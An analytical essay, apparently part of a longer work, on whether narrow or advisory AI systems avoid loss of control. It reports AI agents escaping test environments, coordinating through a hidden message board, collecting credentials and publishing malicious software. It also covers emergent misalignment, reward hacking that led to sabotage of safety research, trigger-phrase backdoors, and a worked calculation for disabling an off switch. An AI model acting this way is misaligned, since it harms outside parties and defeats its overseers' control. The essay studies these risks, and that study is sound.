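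Which type is more dangerous in biology also depends on who is using it. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* that language models mainly lower the barriers for people without much training, because they can explain and troubleshoot, while specialised design tools mainly increase the worst harm an expert could do. On this view, an untrained person gets little from a protein-design tool, but a skilled virologist might get a great deal. A narrow tool is therefore not safer just because fewer people can misuse it.

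Some of the protection has to come from outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, found that this software could not reliably recognise dangerous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. They then worked with the software's makers on patches that greatly improved detection without changing the design tools.

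### Narrow training, broad behaviour

A company that wants a narrow AI system today often fine-tunes a general model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. This can make the model much better at that task, but it leaves most of its other knowledge and ability in place. It can also change how the model behaves on subjects the examples didn't cover.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model made by OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of a single programming task. In each example, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving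 humanity, and others contained dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

A comparison model trained to write secure code behaved normally. So did one trained to write the same insecure code as the original model, but for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the misbehavior. The original examples seem to have caused it by implying that the assistant was quietly sabotaging people who trusted it.

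In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's request included a trigger phrase. The model then answered the unrelated questions normally unless they also included the phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have approved the model.

The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 gives rates of up to 50%. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it was not limited to GPT-4o or to insecure code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

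*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports the same effect in conditions closer to ordinary commercial training. An Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tests. As the cheating became common, the model also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This fits with the earlier result on the computer security class.

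Researchers now have a reasonable idea of why the effect occurs. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in affected models that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Increasing this activity made an unaffected model misaligned, and reducing it made an affected model behave better. It seems that the model had learned what a malicious character is like from its original training, and that the fine-tuning moved it towards playing one.

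Training a general model to behave badly in only one domain can be harder than training it to behave badly in general. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well otherwise. Producing it required a penalty during training whenever its answers on other subjects changed. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which was a more efficient and more stable way to fit the examples.

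The training examples behind these results were bad, in most cases deliberately, so a company that fine-tunes a model on good examples of its task has less to fear. The repair can also take few examples. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless ones. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a hospital that tests its translation model only on translations would probably miss it. A general model in a narrow job therefore loses one of the main advantages of narrowness, because people have to test it on far more than that job.

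An expert system can't fail in this way. If someone tampered with Rule 3 of the boiler program, it would give bad advice about relief valves, but the change couldn't affect its output on unrelated subjects such as world government, because the program contains nothing about them. The same goes for the small translation network. Emergent misalignment is a good argument for systems that are narrow in knowledge and ability, and against treating a fine-tuned general model as one of them.

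### Narrow agents and collusion

Most of the narrow systems discussed so far only answer questions, but Bengio and colleagues also consider narrow agents, such as a self-driving car or a program that runs a robotic laboratory. In their account, an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the drive to pursue goals, and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. Removing any one should prevent most of the danger. A narrow agent has goals and can act, so its safety depends on having too little intelligence outside its specialty. Developers can add a second protection by limiting its actions to the same specialty, so that a driving program can steer and brake but cannot send messages.

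They suggest a way to build such agents that resembles Drexler's. A general AI system without goals would write training material about one carefully chosen subject, and a narrow system would learn only from that. If the subject excluded skills such as persuasion and hacking, there would be "strong assurances" that the narrow system could not escape human control by itself, even if it was far better than any human at its work.

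Bengio and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion. They say that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if the limits on their abilities make the risk small enough, but that the risk can't be eliminated. A narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. Several narrow agents might also collude. For example, one that was good at finding security flaws and another that was good at writing persuasive messages could do together what neither could do alone. They could cooperate without being programmed to, if that was the best way for each to achieve its goal.

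Narrowness makes deliberate conspiracy unlikely, since a system such as a chess engine has no information about other AI systems or how they might be useful to it. But some kinds of collusion require very little knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs had access only to recent prices and their own profits, and they could not communicate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs and then gradually returned to the high price, which made undercutting unprofitable. Customers in this market would have paid more, even though nobody designed the programs to collude.

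These programs could collude to raise prices, but they could not act outside that domain. Bengio and colleagues worry about broader collusion, which would require agents with complementary skills and a way to combine them. Keeping each agent narrow does not rule this out, so their assurance about narrow systems covers only what such a system can do "by itself".

Premise 2's claim about confinement therefore holds only in a weaker form. A system cannot, by itself, cause kinds of harm that require knowledge or abilities it lacks and cannot work out, and this limit lasts only until someone retrains it or replaces it with a more capable version. Within its domain, it can do as much harm as the domain allows.

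## Non-autonomy: what is removed when a system only advises

Premise 1 is that a system with no autonomous element pursues no goals of its own, so it cannot escape human control. People who call a system non-autonomous may mean that it never starts a task unprompted, that it cannot take actions, that it does not choose its outputs for their effects, or that it retains nothing between tasks. Developers can remove any one of these four parts of autonomy without removing the others, and each removal prevents a different kind of problem.

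The boiler program has none of the four. It starts when the caretaker enters some facts, and it stops after displaying its conclusions. Suppose the building's owner adds the missing parts one at a time.

The owner first installs sensors, so the program runs every minute without anyone asking. It can now raise a false alarm at three in the morning. When it ran only on request, the caretaker knew when and why it was running and was there to read the result.

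Next, the owner connects the program to the water valve. A mopped floor and a faulty gauge, which used to trigger a mistaken message, now cause the program to shut off the water. When a program can only advise, its mistakes do damage only if a person fails to catch them.

The owner then replaces the rules with a learned model that picks whichever message leads to the fewest complaints. Tenants complain less when they think the boiler is fine, so the model may learn to report normal pressure during a leak. A system that doesn't choose its outputs for their effects can still be wrong, but nothing pushes it towards misleading people.

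Finally, the owner gives the model a memory that lasts all winter. The model can now follow a plan for months, and an error from November can still affect what it does in February. Resetting a system between tasks prevents both, which is one reason Drexler's specialists begin every task from the same saved copy.

Discussions of autonomy often combine these parts into one scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much a learned model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's output. At the next three levels, the model respectively chooses between two paths, chooses which tool to use, and decides what to do next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should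 build systems at the top level.

This conclusion comes from a review of products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, which gives good reasons to expect the trend but does not measure it. Mitchell and colleagues also list risks that exist at every level of autonomy, such as the inaccuracy of the underlying model. A single scale works best when the parts of autonomy increase together, as they tend to in commercial AI agents, but some of the most instructive cases are systems that have one part and lack another.

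### Why goals matter most

The main argument for premise 1 concerns the third part, choosing outputs for their effects. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal will therefore tend to favour actions that keep it running. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Suppose an AI system has the job of getting a building's heating repaired by Friday. It estimates that there is a 20% chance someone will switch it off, and that it has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 10% chance if it is switched off. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. It then finds a plan that includes disabling the off switch. This takes time away from the repair, so the plan has only an 85% chance of success. Since that is still higher than 74%, a system that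 picks the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch.

The calculation applies to any goal that the system is more likely to achieve while running, not only heating, and it doesn't require a fear of death or a wish for power. Similar reasoning applies to money, computing power and access to other machines, all of which could raise the 90%.

A system can resist being switched off only if it meets three conditions: it selects actions by their outcomes, it has information about the possibility of being switched off, and it has some way to prevent it. Stockfish meets only the first condition, because the only outcomes in its search are chess positions and its only actions are moves. The boiler program meets none of them. It has no estimate of success to raise, and it stops when no rule can fire. The hazard is absent in Kletz's sense, so nobody has to guard against it.

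By this argument, the plan would help a goal-directed system, but such a system won't necessarily follow it. The system may not find the plan, its training may have made it avoid interfering with people, or its goal may be so modest that the extra 11 percentage points are not worth pursuing. But these protections have to work every time, and a system without a goal does not need them.

However, Premise 1 should be corrected slightly to state that the system pursues nothing at all, rather than nothing "of its own". The goal of repairing the heating came from people, and the arithmetic is the same for an assigned goal as for one the system somehow developed.

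### Agents that left their test environments

This argument was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper. Early news coverage, including *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), described the models as having gone rogue. OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

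The models were taking tests of hacking ability, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. It had also cut the test machines off from the internet and intended agents on different tasks to work separately. But the agents left one another messages on an internal server meant for distributing software, and used the same server to reach the internet. In early July, staff rebuilt the server after an outage, incidentally erasing the messages, but the agents had a new message board within days.

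People started all of these tests, so the agents did not begin unprompted. OpenAI had also tried to remove two other parts of autonomy, outside access and persistence beyond a single test. It still let the agents choose actions for their effects, because that was what the tests measured. This was enough to restore the other two parts. The agents gained outside access while trying to solve their tasks, and the message board let some agents continue work that others had begun.

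Some of the agents also did what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. According to OpenAI, they stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and login credentials that might be useful to the group. Tasks that looked impossible seem to have encouraged this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they had read a public description of a stricter marking scheme than the one OpenAI used.

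This is strong evidence that goal-directed agents can seek access nobody gave them, but it comes from unusual circumstances. The models had instructions to hack something, and OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded related kinds of cheating. A model that books flights might behave quite differently.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, so they did not have to break out of the test environment.

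One of these incidents shows how an ordinary goal leads to a search for resources. The model planned to find a hidden piece of information by publishing a malicious software package. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for a number, but they all failed. It then found an email provider that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

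Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That may be correct, but it is not very reassuring, since the goal of finding the hidden information was enough to produce the behaviour. When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest model recognised that they were and carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

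*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act reaches, because it exempts research.

A model that could only display text to a person could not have done any of this by itself. Removing access to actions is therefore a real protection as long as the access is actually gone, which both companies believed was the case.

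### Rules that act without a goal

A program can also act without having any goal. Such a program can do a great deal of harm, but the people who worry most about loss of control sometimes neglect this case because the program cannot resist anyone.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a program to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The program took a person's income for a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

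Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The student's income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program therefore treats $1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the student appears to owe money. The rule works for people who earn the same amount all year but fails for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits.

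*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment, often through private debt collectors. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. Some of those people may have owed money, but averaging could not show who or how much.

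Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had similar trouble a little earlier with MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), a program it used to find fraud in unemployment claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS decided many cases with no employee involved. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but even accurate records can show only that two figures disagree.

Bad data made things worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the $47 million system often lacked information it needed before it accused someone, because of a fault in importing records.

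Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different cases. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the state auditor's figure for people who appealed. The Associated Press (2017) reported on an unfinished review of cases the computer had decided. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, published the results of the completed review, which covered people who had not appealed.

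| Cases counted | Fraud findings that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Appeals, in the auditor's February 2016 review (Open Minds) | 92% |
| Computer-decided cases reviewed by January 2017 (Associated Press) | 93% |
| 40,195 computer-decided cases in the completed review (SBAM) | 85% |
| 22,589 cases in the completed review that also went to an investigator (SBAM) | 44% |

The 85% is the most useful figure for judging the program by itself. People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so the auditor's figure probably overstates how often MiDAS was wrong. But the auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, which kept some from appealing in time. The completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, and the agency overturned 43,928 of the findings. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's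 unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Neither program selected its outputs for their effects, and officials could have switched off either one at any time. Premise 1 was true of both in this sense, but it did little for the people accused on the basis of their outputs, because being able to switch a program off helps only if the people in charge want to do it. According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going for almost three more years.

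These cases also show a gap in the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use, which measures how much a learned model decides. Robodebt would score zero because people wrote all the rules. Those rules gave people control over what the program did in general, but a debt notice could still go out without anyone having looked at that person's case. The scale has the same gap for fixed-rule trading programs, which can lose money faster than anyone can step in.

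### When a person has the last word

The obvious remedy is to make the program advisory, so that it flags a suspicious case and an employee decides. Its success depends on how people treat the advice. They may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing a problem because the computer did not flag it.

The last two rows of the table show roughly how much a human reviewer can help. Fraud findings that also went to an investigator were wrong about half as often as those from the computer alone. That is a big improvement, but 44% of the findings that involved an investigator, about 9,900, were still wrong.

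Automation bias is only one possible explanation. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases they reviewed may have been harder or more suspicious than the rest. Investigators may also have had the same incomplete records as the program. If so, even investigators who completely distrusted the program would have made some of the same mistakes. A person provides an independent check only if they have other information and enough time to use it.

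Improving the adviser does not necessarily make its advice safer to rely on, because users may check a more reliable system less carefully. Suppose a program gives dangerous advice once in a hundred cases and its users catch 90% of the errors. One case in a thousand then goes wrong. If a new version gives dangerous advice only once in five hundred cases, but its users have relaxed and catch only half of the errors, one case in a thousand still goes wrong.

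An advisory system is more worrying if it chooses its advice for the effect on the user. Karnofsky's argument that Google Maps would gain nothing by tricking a driver assumes that the program's job ends when it shows the route. If developers instead trained a navigation program to maximise how often drivers accept its suggestions, it might learn to understate the traffic on the route it recommends. It still couldn't steer the car, but it would influence where the driver went. Seeing a tool's plans therefore protects users much less if the tool chose what to show for its effect on them.

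This is also why the parts of autonomy need separate attention. Keeping a person in charge of actions works well against accidental mistakes that the person can recognise. It works less well against wrong advice that happens to be persuasive, and worse still against advice the system selected to persuade.

### Catastrophe without an agent

Premise 1 is about systems that get out of human control, but a catastrophe might not require loss of control, because people can supply the agency. An AI system that seized power would need great technical ability, skill at planning, and an understanding of how people gain and keep power. Governments, armies and criminal groups already have the last two, so they may need a machine only for the technical work.

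Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It is a modest example of the harm a system can do when people supply the strategy. It spread and acted without a person approving each step, but it contained no AI, and its makers had worked out the strategy before they released it. A far more capable system could carry out many kinds of attack in this way. If AI systems gain technical ability before reliable long-term planning, this danger will come earlier than the danger from agents.

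Removing goals may even make misuse easier, because a program that only answers questions answers whoever asks. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests or write a rule that blocks them, but a system does not have these safeguards just because it is a tool.

Defenders of tools can reply that misuse is a different problem with more familiar remedies. People who misuse a tool have to recruit helpers, communicate and buy equipment, which gives the police a chance to notice them. Companies can turn customers away, and governments can require licences, prosecute offenders and sign treaties. One person can also direct only so many systems at once. Most importantly, a tool does not resist being stopped. If the police arrest its owner, it will not continue the plan or hide a copy of itself, whereas a goal-directed system might do both.

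This reply justifies treating the two dangers separately, but familiar remedies do not always work. Governments have not fully prevented the spread of nuclear weapons, even though making them takes rare materials and large factories. Anyone who obtains the weights of a learned model can copy them for almost nothing. The remedies also depend on the authorities not misusing the tool themselves, but Robodebt was a government programme. A world with only advisory AI systems would still need strong controls on the people who used them.

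Premise 1 therefore covers one kind of harm, in which a system works to keep or extend its own power to act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. It does not cover mistakes that a program carries out automatically, bad advice that people follow, or deliberate misuse. It guarantees against the harm it covers only if the system does not choose its outputs for their effects. If the system does, removing its memory or its access to actions makes the harm less likely, but the system may get around these restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did. "Advisory" usually refers to a system's access to actions, which engineers can inspect. It is much harder to find out whether a learned model chooses its advice for its effects, because this can happen without anyone having designed it.

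## How goal-directed behaviour can arise without being designed in

Hidden autonomy is goal-directed or self-starting behaviour that nobody designed or declared. It can come from training that rewards a system for what its outputs cause, from planning that a network learns because planning helps it do its task, from predictions that change the thing they predict, or from a program that turns an advisory system's answers into actions. Systems built from hand-written rules avoid some of these causes, but not all.

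### Training that rewards effects

Suppose a news site uses a program to choose which stories readers see. A varied selection gets an average of 0.5 clicks a round. Sensational stories get only 0.4 in the first round, because most readers don't care for them yet. But reading them shifts readers' tastes, and from the second round on, sensational stories get 0.8.

| Stories shown | Clicks in round 1 | Clicks in each later round | Total over ten rounds |
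|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Sensational | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.6 |

If training counts only clicks in the current round, the program learns to show varied stories, which get 0.5 clicks against 0.4 for sensational ones. If training counts clicks over ten rounds, it learns to show sensational stories, which get 7.6 clicks against 5.0. Sensational stories also get more clicks over two rounds, 1.2 against 1.0. Showing them changes readers' tastes, though nobody asked for that and the program needs no concept of taste to do it. The program is also purely advisory, because readers decide for themselves what to click.

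Counting only the current round does not always solve the problem. A company might train its program on single rounds, compare several versions over a month, and keep the version with the most clicks. The comparison then rewards effects on later rounds, which the training was supposed to ignore. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system does not learn to act on it, even though doing so would raise its score. A change in the training method can reveal the incentive, so that the system learns to act on it.

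In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting gains the program half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program that always defects therefore loses half a point every round, while one that always cooperates breaks even. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should defect. In this game, cooperation is the worrying result because it means the program is giving up points now to improve its own future situation.

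With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but in large populations the programs often learned to cooperate. A copy that happened to cooperate made its own next round better, so it was more likely to score well and be duplicated.

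Krueger and colleagues also found this behaviour without comparing copies, when they used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This was probably because it usually repeated its last choice, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds and benefit from them. The method then counted that benefit towards the value of the current choice, although the previous choice had caused it.

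The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it. Population-based training made the program better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, even though the measure of success was the same with and without this training. The extra drift appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive to change readers' interests.

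A partial remedy is to move each copy to a different simulated environment after every round, so that another copy benefits from whatever it did. This lowered cooperation in the game to nearly normal levels in most cases but did not work well in the news simulation.

These are toy systems, and the researchers built the shift in tastes into the simulation, so the results are not evidence of how easily real readers' tastes change. But they show that changing only the training method, with the official objective left the same, can produce a system that exploits its effects on the world.

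A narrow system can develop goal-directed behaviour without being designed to, as the program in the cooperation game did with just one adjustable number. General models can too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards an answer for its effect on the rater.

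Hand-written rules do not adjust themselves, so they undergo this kind of selection only when people choose between versions. If a welfare agency tried fifty versions of its fraud rules and kept whichever recovered the most money, it might end up with one that worked by frightening people out of appealing. Officials could read every rule in that version and might still not know why it recovered the most.

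### Planning that a narrow network learns

Stockfish looks ahead because programmers wrote a search procedure for it, but a neural network can learn to look ahead without one. The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives a position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers.

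A network could play chess well by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without considering any future move. To find out whether Leela does consider future moves, the researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They looked at three moves in each puzzle: Leela's own, the opponent's reply, and Leela's next move.

Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. In the main test, the researchers ran the network on a puzzle and replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered board. If Leela then gave the right move a much lower probability, that square must have held information it was using. Replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land, in one of the later layers, typically had an effect like cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50%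 to 13%. The effect was much smaller for nearly all the other squares.

The researchers then investigated how this information reached the decision about the first move. Leela has about 1.5 million numbers that control how much information passes from one square to another. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of them to zero, on the path from the third move's square to the first move's, was enough to cut a 50% probability for the first move to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that reads a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the best third move with 92% accuracy.

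The tampering makes this convincing, because a probe alone could pick up information that the network holds but never uses. But the study used deliberately difficult puzzles, so it does not show that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Sokoban is a better test of longer plans. In this computer game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure or model of how the game works.

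The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network seemed to start with an obvious route, abandon it because it was blocked, and build a longer one. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the network stand still for five turns before playing.

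The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as one it would never take. If the arrows were its plan, the network should now take the long route. It did so in 90–99% of attempts when the choice was about its own path, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56–81% when the choice was about where to push a box. Random changes of similar size produced the long route at most about a third of the time on average.

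Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban. The network stores future pushes in particular groups of internal numbers and extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace them. Programmers have long written this kind of backtracking into search procedures by hand.

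The developers of these networks wanted them to win, but nobody designed the planning. Leela's case is more relevant to advisory systems because its training never directly rewarded the network for choosing a winning move. Instead, the training adjusted the network's move probabilities to match how often a search had examined each move. Learning to imitate the results of planning was apparently enough to teach the network to do some planning itself.

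A network can plan ahead and still produce an output that doesn't match the plan. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of the chess network Leela had the right move but its final answer was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally in them, but the last layers overrode the result in favour of safer-looking moves. When the researchers counteracted that tendency, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

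Evidence of planning inside a system does not prove that planning controls what the system does. But a system can have abilities that do not appear in its answers and that a small change can bring out, so safety tests that examine only the answers may miss them.

Goal-directed behaviour can arise this way in narrow learned models, but not in hand-written rules, which plan only if someone writes a planner. These studies show that a narrow learned model can contain goal-directed machinery even if its designers didn't build it in. The domain still limits what such a model can plan about. A Sokoban network's plans consist of steps and pushes, and it has no information about its own off switch. A general model can plan about anything it has learned about, including people and computers.

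### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can influence the world simply because people hear it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers about an imminent collision. If the warning works, the drivers brake and avoid the collision, so the prediction turns out to be false. Other predictions come true because someone made them, as when a forecast that an asset's price will rise persuades people to buy it.

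A widely read service might publish the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. A low figure would keep depositors calm, and the real probability would be 10%, while a high figure would make them rush to withdraw their money, raising the probability to 99%. Either forecast, 10% or 99%, would be accurate if published, so evidence about the bank's finances cannot show which one the service should publish.

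A training method could still favour one of the two forecasts. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. The average score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, for the 10% forecast, and 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, for the 99% forecast. The second score is about nine times better because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict. A system trained on the results of its own published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank runs, even if its only objective was accuracy.

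Krueger and colleagues produced simple goal-directed behaviour in the laboratory without designing it in. Their program had to predict two random quantities, and the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Programs with ordinary training kept their predictions near zero. Those that also went through population-based training often made the higher prediction, which worsened their current score but made the next round easier.

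Sometimes no published forecast is accurate. Suppose that all drivers avoid a bridge when an app gives it more than a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and all use it otherwise. A forecast of 90% empties the bridge, and one of 10% jams it. Whatever the app publishes will be wrong, so somebody has to decide which error is preferable.

A forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts, whether it comes from a general, narrow or hand-written system. For example, a rule that labels a bank unsafe when its deposits fall by a tenth could start a run on that bank. But the rule would apply the label whether or not a run improved its record. The influence becomes goal-directed only when something selects forecasts for their effects. A training method could do this, and so could a manager who keeps the forecasting formula with the best results.

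### A loop around an adviser

A system that only answers questions can become part of an agent if something else acts on its answers. For example, a shop might use a system that suggests ways to increase sales. An employee could write a short script that asks the system what to change, makes the change on the shop's website, and asks again an hour later with the latest sales figures.

The adviser still only gives advice, and the script only copies text, but together they choose actions for their results and change course when the results are poor. The script lets the system start by itself, act and keep a record, and the wording of the question gives it a goal. The adviser alone lacked all four of these parts of autonomy. If false claims about discounts increase sales, the shop may soon be making them, even though nobody there decided to mislead customers.

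People, instead of a script, can feed a system's outputs back into its inputs by acting on them. If most drivers in a city follow the same navigation app, its advice determines much of the traffic, and the app bases its next advice on data from that traffic.

This route applies to all three kinds of system, but to different degrees. The boiler program forms such a loop once it has sensors and a valve, but it can only take actions that someone listed in the rules. A narrow learned adviser might find a combination of settings within its domain that no engineer would have thought of. A general adviser can suggest anything that people can put into words, including changes to the script that carries out its suggestions.

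### Two arguments about powerful tools

In a 2012 reply to Karnofsky's tool proposal, Yudkowsky argued that displaying a plan is much harder to program than it sounds. A powerful planner could explain any plan in countless ways, so it needs an exact rule for choosing an explanation. One candidate is to choose the explanation that gives the user the most accurate beliefs about the plan's consequences. To follow this rule, a program has to model the user, predict the effect of each possible explanation, and choose accordingly. Its behaviour towards the user is therefore goal-directed before anyone has acted on the plan.

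Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how such a rule can go wrong. A patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient gives up and dies. The prediction is accurate, the disease is gone, and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring the planner on how good the outcome is would not fix the problem, because a false explanation might be the best way to get the user to do the right thing.

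Checking the plans might not help much either. The full reason for a chess computer's move may involve billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people might be unable to confirm by reasoning that the protein would work. A developer could require plans to be understandable, but the program would then choose explanations based on how understandable they seemed.

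Yudkowsky argued that making a planning tool safe would take largely the same expertise as making an agent safe. He did not conclude that tools are as dangerous as agents, and he accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design.

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could propose would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A good plan makes the best use of the resources available, and such a tool is itself one of those resources. Suppose a hospital asks the tool how to shorten its waiting times. The tool estimates that hiring nurses would cut them by 12%, a new timetable by 15%, and letting the tool run the booking system by 30%. It ranks the last plan first because that plan has the highest score.

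The hospital can reject a tool's plan, which is a real advantage of tools over agents, but it might not easily recognise a plan it should reject. Armstrong notes that the plan could be complicated and turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. The second case would form a loop in which people carry out the tool's advice and then consult it again.

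The natural objection to both arguments is that they don't describe any familiar tool. One commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that Google Maps does not give people the route to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Google Maps searches only through roads, so it can't recommend that it be made an agent, and it doesn't need an elaborate model of its user to find a route. A tool can recommend being made an agent only if the plans it considers include changes to itself, and it can choose explanations for their effect on the user only if it can predict or learn that effect.

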